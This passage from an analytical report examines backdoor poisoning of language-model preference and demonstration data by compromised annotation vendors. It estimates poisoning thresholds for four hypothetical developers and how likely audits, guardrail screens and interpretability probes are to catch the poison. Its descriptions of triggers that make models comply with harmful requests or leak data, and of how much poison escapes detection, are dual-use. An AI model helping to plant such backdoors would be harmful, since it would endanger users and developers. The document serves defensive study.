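Even if the reviewer misses nine out of ten poisoned items, the larger attack is still easy to catch by checking a few hundred items instead of 100. The smaller attack will probably escape an audit of 1,000 items unless the reviewer recognizes nearly every poisoned item, and even then the chance of catching it is only about 50%.

For flipped labels, r may be low. A reviewer who checks 100 honest pairs will disagree with about 27 of the labels, and each of those disagreements looks much like a poisoned pair. If the vendor flipped 16.7% of its labels, the expected number of disagreements would rise to 35. Chance alone moves the number by 4 or 5, so the developer could still be unsure after 100 checks, even though about 17 of the checked pairs would be poisoned. With 1,000 checks, the expected number would rise from 274 to 349, which is well beyond chance.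 At f = 0.083%, the expected number in 1,000 checks would rise by less than one.

Poisoned items would not stand out by their subject matter either. Rando and Tramèr point out that safety data are supposed to contain harmful prompts and harmful answers, since training has to teach the model which answers to avoid. A reviewer who searched for harmful text would find it throughout the unpoisoned data too.

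A demonstration gives the reviewer more evidence. In a refusal dataset, one answer that complies with a dangerous request is an obvious mistake. In a recording of an agent, a reviewer should question why a customer's details went to an unknown server. For these items, r could be close to 100% if a person reads the whole example. For a slanted answer on a political subject, r is somewhere in between.

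### Several labels for each item

Many developers collect several labels per item and use the majority verdict. This protects well against a few malicious annotators. If 5% of annotators are malicious and the developer assigns three at random to each item, malicious annotators will be the majority on only 0.7% of items.

One malicious annotator can still win the vote when an honest one makes a mistake. With the 16% error rate implied by InstructGPT's figures, and assuming independent errors, at least one of two honest annotators would be wrong on 30% of pairs, so the vote reduces the malicious annotator's success rate from 100% to 30%. A vote among three honest annotators would be wrong on 7% of pairs. Each overruled label also adds to a record of disagreement that the developer can examine.

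None of this works against a compromised vendor that supplies all three labels. Someone who could alter its files could change every label on a chosen pair so that all three agreed. This arrangement may be common. In the finished HelpSteer3 dataset, items have an average of three judgements, and each item's judgements all came from the same company. High agreement among them would be good evidence against tampering by a few annotators, but almost no evidence against tampering by the company.

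The second opinion has to come from outside the vendor, but the developer does not need one for every item. It can have another vendor or its own staff label a random sample as an audit, and the same formula applies.

### Screening the data automatically

Software can read every item, which removes the problem of sampling. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which developers normally use to flag unsafe text, on the poisoned recordings described earlier. The table gives the web agent results for examples the attacker inserted directly and for recordings made on web pages with planted instructions (the "environment" columns).

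| Guardrail model | Direct: poisoned flagged | Direct: honest flagged | Environment: poisoned flagged | Environment: honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 69.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

All four models failed as filters for direct poisoning. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged the most poisoned examples, but it flagged an even higher proportion of the clean ones. In the shop assistant's recordings, it flagged about half of the clean data, apparently because those conversations include addresses and credit card numbers. No model caught more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned examples in those recordings.

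AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples and raised no false alarms on the honest web data, which is a real success. Boisvert and colleagues dismiss it because, by their count, 372 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would remain (the percentage implies about 381), more than the 225 that produced some successful attacks in their direct poisoning test. But both counts are below the 454 that made the attack reliable, and nobody trained an agent on the filtered data, so the filter might have left the attack intact or largely disabled it.

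The comparison also assumes that the developer would delete the flagged examples and carry on. More than 800 flagged examples with no false alarms would reveal that someone had attacked the data, and the developer could then find out which web pages or tools those examples had in common. A developer may need only one clear example to discover an attack, although removing it requires finding nearly all of the poison.

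By that standard, even AprielGuard's weak result on direct poisoning has some value. If 454 of 45,000 examples were poisoned and its detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, it would flag about 14 poisoned examples and 276 unpoisoned ones. Reading all 290 would turn up about five times as many poisoned examples as reading a random sample of the same size. AprielGuard would not help on the shop assistant's data, where it flagged unpoisoned examples more often than poisoned ones.

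A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys 21 published evaluations of defences against a related attack, which poisons documents that a model looks up while answering. Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-alarm rate for the setting at which the defence would operate.

### Testing the trained model

A developer can also test the model after training, but accuracy on ordinary prompts is a poor test for a backdoor. It did not reveal the poisoning in the 7B reward models or in Rando and Tramèr's 13B reward models. On prompts without the trigger, the unpoisoned 13B model scored 76.6%, and the poisoned ones scored between 75.0% and 77.0%.

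Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *PoisonBench*, which tested 22 language models trained with DPO. They planted backdoors that made the models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Without the trigger, the frequency of these mentions usually differed from a clean model's by less than 2 percentage points. Llama 2 13B was an exception, with differences of 16 points for Starbucks and 9 for Tesla, which a developer would have noticed if it tracked brand names.

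In another, less stealthy experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with a backdoor that made its answers less helpful. Without the trigger, the model's helpfulness score differed from the clean model's by 12 points with DPO and by 21 points with IPO, a related method that is less prone to overfitting. Averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, the damage done by the trigger fell from 30.0 points with DPO to 22.7 with IPO. Changing the training method therefore made the attack easier to notice and less effective, though 22.7 points is still a lot of damage.

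rDPO, a method built for noisy labels, hardly helped, with average damage of 28.6 points. Flipped labels that share a trigger differ from ordinary noise because they all train the model to follow the same rule.

Testers may not need to guess the exact trigger. Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to give unhelpful answers when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 or 2025. The model also gave unhelpful answers for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. Its helpfulness score was about 63 for years up to 2023 and between 27 and 32 from 2024 onwards. They see this as a sign that backdoors are hard to detect, since a developer cannot list all the triggers. But testers also have more chances to set off a backdoor that responds to many inputs.

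A model's internal activity can reveal more than its answers do. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examines a 7B reward model that Rando and Tramèr released, with 10% of its training data poisoned. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small classifier then uses these features to predict whether the trigger has reversed the model's preference.

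On HH-RLHF, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time, while one that used the raw internal activity was right 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Suppressing the features that the trigger activated restored 95.1% of the reversed preferences and left 95.6% of the ordinary ones correct. The method also identified the trigger by highlighting the words that had activated those features.

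These are the best results for a defender in this area, but the classifier was trained on examples containing the known trigger. A developer that already knew the trigger could search the training data for it. The main experiment did not test the harder task of finding a trigger that nobody has identified.

False alarms would also matter if a developer used such a classifier to screen a vendor's deliveries. Suppose it misclassified poisoned and honest pairs at the same rate, and it screened the 300,000 pairs from the opening example. If 50,000 pairs were poisoned, 72% of those it flagged would be poisoned. If 250 were poisoned, it would flag about 232 of them along with 21,900 honest pairs, so only about 1% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. That is still 12 times the proportion in the full delivery, so auditing the flagged pairs would be more useful than auditing a random sample.

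Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tool-use tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to a mismatch between the test tasks and the examples used to train the detector on normal activity. A developer with better-matched examples might get fewer.

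IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the largest research programme on this problem. Several teams worked from 2020 to find backdoors in finished models, with mixed results. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports that two approaches worked. Searching a model's weights for statistical oddities is fast but loses accuracy on large models. Reconstructing a trigger from the model's behaviour needs much more computing power but did better as the models grew.

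Neither approach solved the problem for large language models, which have too many possible inputs to search. The teams also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor completely. They found that models trained on clean data can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, so a detector that finds something like a backdoor has not necessarily found an attack.

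The programme concentrated on organisations that receive a finished model and cannot inspect its training data. However, a developer that buys data from vendors and has recorded who supplied each item can trace a suspicious behaviour back to the examples that contain it and see whether they came from one vendor, project or annotator.

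## Working out the comparison for four developers

The four developers and their vendors' shares are hypothetical, but some of the dataset sizes match real ones. Each threshold comes from the experiment most similar to the attack. The formulas then give the poison count k and the fraction f of its own work that the vendor would have to corrupt. An attack can be trivially feasible only if f is no higher than the honest error rate. That rate is about 16% for preference labels, judging by agreement among the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data.

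### Case 1: one vendor supplies every comparison

The first developer has 42,500 harmlessness comparisons, all from one vendor, so s is 100%. The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the finished model help with harmful requests on any subject. Rando and Tramèr planted such a backdoor through PPO by poisoning 5% of the pairs, so the vendor would have to corrupt 5% of its pairs, or about 2,127. The rate and count formulas give the same result here because the dataset is the same size as the one in their experiment.

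Rando and Tramèr call poisoning at this rate "likely impractical", which is reasonable for a single annotator, the attacker they had in mind. About 200 people annotated *HelpSteer*, and if that many shared 42,500 comparisons equally, each would label about 212. One annotator could corrupt the reward model by falsifying all of their labels, but putting a backdoor in the finished model would take ten annotators doing the same. A compromised vendor would have to change only one pair in 20 to create that backdoor, which is well below the rate of honest errors.

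Some real datasets depend on one vendor this heavily, although nothing suggests that anyone tampered with them. Scale AI's annotators labelled all of HelpSteer and all of *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which contains 9,125 comparisons according to Wang and colleagues. In a dataset that small, the count formula gives the higher estimate of f, because 2,127 pairs would be 23% of the total, while 5% would be only 456 pairs.

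Ordinary checks would probably miss the attack in case 1. Flipping 5% of the labels lowers agreement with outside labelers too little to stand out, and the developer has no other vendor to compare with this one.

For HelpSteer, Scale AI had at least two people review each annotation, and NVIDIA then ran its own checks. Someone who controlled Scale AI's files could change the annotations after its reviewers had finished, so only NVIDIA's checks could catch the changes. Scale AI also gave the annotators of HelpSteer2-Preference a hotline for reporting concerns anonymously. The hotline might expose a manager who told annotators to falsify labels, but not an intruder who altered the files.

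The 5% threshold may be too low for a developer that buys its demonstrations from another vendor. In their main runs, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the demonstrations as well as the pairs, and Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the pairs was not enough without poisoned demonstrations.

### Case 2: 30% of a large dataset

The second developer has 1,418,091 comparisons, the number that Meta collected for Llama 2. One vendor supplied 30% of them, or about 425,000. The attacker wants the same backdoor as in case 1.

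If the threshold is 5% of the dataset, the vendor must corrupt about 70,900 pairs, or 16.7% of its work. If the threshold is 2,127 pairs, the vendor must corrupt 0.5% of its work. InstructGPT's contractors averaged 830 items each. At that rate, 70,900 pairs would be the entire output of 85 people, and 2,127 pairs that of three.

Meta's list of reward-modelling data also included about 1.5 million comparisons from open datasets, and counting these widens the gap further. A vendor that supplied 30% of Meta's own comparisons would have supplied 14.6% of the full list. To poison 5% of that list, it would have had to corrupt 34% of its work, while the count formula would still give 0.5%.

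A developer that relabelled about 1,000 pairs would have a good chance of noticing the larger attack. If 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned, agreement between the original and new labels would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. A random sample of 600 pairs would have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned pair, but the reviewer would probably mistake it for an ordinary disagreement.

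A developer's procedures can make an attack harder even if they don't detect it. Meta's annotators wrote the prompts themselves, so a normal delivery could have included a trigger. But for the safety data, they also labeled each answer as safe or unsafe, and Meta excluded pairs in which the preferred answer was unsafe and the other was safe. Many poisoned pairs would have fallen into that category if the attacker had only swapped the preferences. The attacker would also have had to falsify the safety labels, which a compromised vendor could do.

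### Case 3: a small share that covers a whole field

In the third case, a vendor supplies 50,000 of 500,000 comparisons, or 10%. All 50,000 are about medicine, and no other vendor covers that subject. The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model give dangerous medical advice.

The closest experiment is Rando and Tramèr's attack on conversations about murder, which reached the finished model at a poisoning rate of 3%. The vendor's share within medicine is 100%, so if the threshold there is also 3%, the vendor would have to corrupt 1,500 pairs, or 3% of its work.

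However, Rando and Tramèr's 3% was a percentage of all the harmlessness comparisons, not just those about murder. The directly comparable figure is 3% of the developer's 500,000 comparisons, which is 15,000, or 30% of the vendor's work.

The paper contains enough information to estimate roughly what share of the murder conversations were poisoned. In their tests of reward models, Rando and Tramèr poisoned murder conversations amounting to as much as 5% of the dataset, so it must have contained at least 2,127 of them. The 1,276 used to plant the backdoor in the finished model were therefore at most 60% of the murder conversations. The researchers tested their other ways of choosing pairs at 10% but report no murder run at that rate. If that was because they had too few murder conversations, there were fewer than 4,253, and the poisoned ones made up at least 30%.

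The poisoning rate that worked within the topic was therefore probably 10 to 20 times the 3% assumed for medicine. The low estimate is easier to defend if it is based on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their rate. If 1,276 pairs are enough for any single subject, the vendor would need to corrupt 2.6% of its work, but nobody has tested that number with medical data or in a dataset of 500,000 pairs.

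A percentage makes even less sense in a very small field. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, or about 170 comparisons, and 3% of those is about five pairs. No experiment suggests that five preference pairs could plant a backdoor. The safer assumption for a small field is that an attacker needs both a minimum rate and a minimum count.

Many specialised fields also make up less than 10% of a dataset. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, coding makes up 6.93% of the comparisons and languages other than English make up 5.19%. To poison 3% of the whole dataset, a vendor that supplied all the coding comparisons would have to corrupt 43% of them, and one that supplied all the multilingual comparisons would have to corrupt 58%.

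Poison in one field can still affect how a reward model scores responses in other fields. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned 1% of the dataset, using only conversations about murder, the 7B reward model's accuracy on their general test set fell to 36.3% with the trigger present. When they poisoned randomly chosen conversations instead, it fell to 42.3%. The backdoor in the finished model had limited effect outside the poisoned topic, so the reward model's errors matter most if the developer also uses it for other purposes, such as labelling more data.

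Corrupting 3% of the medical labels would lower agreement by about 1.4 points, and the developer would need outside medical experts to measure the drop. The developer would also find it hard to know what level of agreement to expect. Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer3 with weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and gives large disagreements more weight. Kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual data and between 0.894 and 0.897 for the other three subsets. Since Translated labelled all the multilingual data and nothing else, the difference could come from the vendor, the prompts or the languages. Corrupting 30% of the medical labels would lower agreement by about 14 points, which would be hard to explain in any of these ways.

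### Case 4: a small share of two datasets

The fourth developer's datasets are the same size as those in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, with 4,500 refusals and about 42,500 preference pairs. One vendor supplies 3% of each, or 135 refusals and about 1,275 pairs. The attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger sentence.

The vendor cannot poison 5% of the preference pairs, because it supplies only 3%. But if the developer uses DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs may be enough. The vendor would then have to corrupt about 22 refusals (16.7% of those it wrote) and 425 pairs (33.3% of those it supplies). It could instead poison 2% of the pairs and no refusals, but that would take two thirds of the pairs it supplies.

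The combined attack that worked against PPO in the experiments poisoned 5% of the pairs, which is more than the vendor supplies. Even if the developer uses DPO, attacks aimed at other behaviours might fail, since Wu and colleagues had only limited success with 10% of the pairs poisoned.

The fraction of its refusals that the vendor must corrupt depends on what its 3% share refers to. If the vendor supplies 3% of all 24,500 demonstrations, or 735, and writes only refusals, it supplies 16.3% of the refusals and has to corrupt only 3.1% of its own. The requirement for preference pairs stays at 33.3%.

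If both datasets were ten times as large and success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, the vendor would have to corrupt only 1.7% of its refusals and 3.3% of its preference pairs. The evidence that the number matters is stronger for demonstrations than for preference pairs, so the 1.7% estimate is more credible.

At the original size, a developer that audited this vendor would probably notice the poisoning. Reading 17 of its refusal examples would give a 95% chance of finding one that complies with a harmful request, and agreement on its preference pairs would fall by about 15 points. An audit of the whole dataset could easily miss the poisoning, though. A random sample of 1,000 preference pairs would include about 30 from this vendor, ten of them poisoned. These would add only four or five disagreements to the 270 or so the developer would expect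 anyway.

### Results for the four cases

The table lists every estimate, and the last column assumes that the developer audits the vendor separately but does not search for triggers.

| Case | Vendor's share | Assumed threshold | Poison count k | Required f | Would ordinary checks probably notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of 42,500 pairs | 5% of the pairs | 2,127 | 5% | No |
| 2 | 30% of 1,418,091 pairs | 5% of the pairs | about 70,900 | 16.7% | Yes, with about 1,000 outside labels |
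| 2 | 30% of 1,418,091 pairs | 2,127 pairs | 2,127 | 0.5% | No |
| 3 | 10% of 500,000 pairs, all of one field | 3% of the field | 1,500 | 3% | No |
| 3 | 10% of 500,000 pairs, all of one field | 3% of the pairs | 15,000 | 30% | Yes, with outside experts |
| 4 (DPO) | 3% of 4,500 refusals | 0.5% of the refusals | about 22 | 16.7% | Yes |
| 4 (DPO) | 3% of 42,500 pairs | 1% of the pairs | about 425 | 33.3% | Yes |

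The two rows for case 4 describe a single attack that needs both kinds of poison, whereas in cases 2 and 3 the two rows are competing estimates for the same attack.

### Changing the vendor's share

The next table shows how the required f changes with the vendor's share. The 5% column is for Rando and Tramèr's general backdoor, the 3% column is for RankPoison, which made answers longer, and the 1% column is for the web agent that Boisvert and colleagues trained to leak private data. The last two columns use counts. One applies Rando and Tramèr's 2,127 pairs to the large dataset in case 2. The other uses a dataset of 100,000 and the 90 demonstrations that were enough for Souly and colleagues to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German.

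| Share s | 5% | 3% | 1% | 2,127 of 1,418,091 | 90 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Out of reach | Out of reach | 100% | 15% | 9% |
| 3% | Out of reach | 100% | 33% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 3% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 0.75% | 0.45% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 10% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.18% |
| 100% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.09% |

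Halving a vendor's share doubles f in every column, under both formulas. Reducing the share from 30% to 3% makes a 5% threshold impossible for the vendor to reach. But with a threshold of 2,127 pairs in the large dataset, the same reduction only raises f from 0.5% to 5%, which is still below the rate of honest errors in preference labels.

If the honest error rate is e and the threshold is a rate p*, the smallest share that keeps f at or below e is

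s = p* / e

If e is 16%, a vendor must supply 31% of the comparisons to reach a 5% threshold and 19% to reach a 3% threshold. To reach 2,127 pairs in the large dataset, it must supply only 0.9%. Most vendors a developer used at that scale would probably supply more than that.

Honest workers make fewer serious mistakes in demonstrations, since few would accidentally write an answer that leaks private data. If we guess that their error rate is 1%, a vendor would have to supply all of the web agent's recordings for f to be that low. For the 90 examples that make a model switch languages, f would reach 1% if the vendor supplied 9% of the dataset.

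A vendor's share of the data is most likely to determine whether an attack succeeds when the attacker wants a broad change, such as RankPoison's longer answers, because honest data from other vendors probably counteracts the poison. A vendor with 10% of the dataset would have to flip 30% of its labels to poison 3% of the whole dataset, but RankPoison's filter would leave it too few suitable pairs to flip that many.

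An attacker who only wants to make the model worse may not face a threshold at all. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measures this damage as

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a clean model) − 1

using ordinary text to test both models. In its pretraining experiments, Δ roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate. Under such a law, the damage one vendor can do grows smoothly with s × f, so a larger share always allows more damage.

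Preference attacks may show a similar gradual pattern. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the PoisonBench experiments found a log-linear relationship between the percentage of poisoned data and its effect. If this means that each tenfold increase in the percentage adds a similar amount to the effect, cutting a vendor's share from 30% to 3% would weaken its attack by about that amount, not by nine tenths. An attack below a threshold could then still do some harm.

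### Splitting the work among vendors

A developer might try to reduce the risk by buying from more vendors. Suppose it divides the 1,418,091 comparisons equally among m vendors, each with an independent 1% chance of being compromised. The 1% is only an illustration.

| Vendors (m) | Required f, 5% threshold | Required f, 2,127 pairs | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.15% | 1% |
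| 3 | 15% | 0.45% | 3% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 3% | 18.2% |
| 25 | Out of reach | 3.7% | 22.2% |

If an attack's success depends on the percentage of the dataset that is poisoned, splitting the work among vendors makes poisoning harder. With four equal vendors, one acting alone would have to corrupt 20% of its work to poison 5% of the dataset, and that 20% would exceed the honest error rate. With more than 20 equal vendors, no single vendor could poison 5%, because each would supply less than that.

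If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, splitting the work among vendors may make an attack more likely. Each of ten vendors could supply 2,127 poisoned pairs by corrupting 1.5% of its work, so the developer would have ten possible points of failure instead of one. The required f would stay below 16% with as many as 106 vendors. Splitting the work makes each attack slightly easier to notice, but an ordinary audit of preference labels would be barely more likely to detect 1.5% corruption than the 0.15% a single vendor would need.

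A cap on each vendor's contribution works if it is below the number of items the attacker needs. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model trained on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples adopted the planted persona 77.3% of the time when the researchers used the name Michael. A model trained for the same number of steps on 100 poisoned and 20,500 clean examples did so 7.7% of the time. Limiting every vendor to 100 examples would have prevented most of the effect.

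A cap that low would be impractical for a large dataset. The developer in case 2 would need at least 668 vendors to keep each one below 2,127 comparisons. It also could not rely on the other vendors' honest work to dilute the poison, because adding clean examples of the same kind initially made the persona more common.

The figures in the last column of the table also depend on the vendors being independent, which they often are not. The malware that reached Mercor was in an open-source tool that many companies use, and the same person can work for several vendors. An intruder who could alter the deliveries of five vendors with 6% each would have the same 30% share as the vendor in case 2.

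Unrelated attackers are less of a concern because their poison does not necessarily add up. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1% of the refusals used for SFT with one trigger and 3% of the reward model's pairs with another, then trained the model with PPO. The first trigger had no measurable effect on how harmful the answers were, and the second had almost none.

A vendor's share of a field also depends on how the developer divides the work. If the developer gives medicine to one vendor and law to another, each supplies a small share of the dataset but all of the data in its field, as in case 3. If the developer divides every field among several vendors at random, no vendor controls a field, and the developer can compare their work on similar items.

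*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to keep the vendors' data separate enough for such comparisons. PAC learning is a mathematical framework for studying whether an algorithm can get close to the best possible model with enough data. In that framework, no algorithm can reliably do so when an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of a single dataset, but it becomes possible when the data come from several sources and the adversary controls fewer than half of them.

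That guarantee no longer holds if the developer merges all the sources into one dataset and then relies on a robust training method. The paper covers learning problems in general, so it does not establish how well language models would resist a backdoor. But the same principle applies to audits, because a developer that discards the vendors' names when mixing the data can no longer check whether one vendor's labels differ from the rest.
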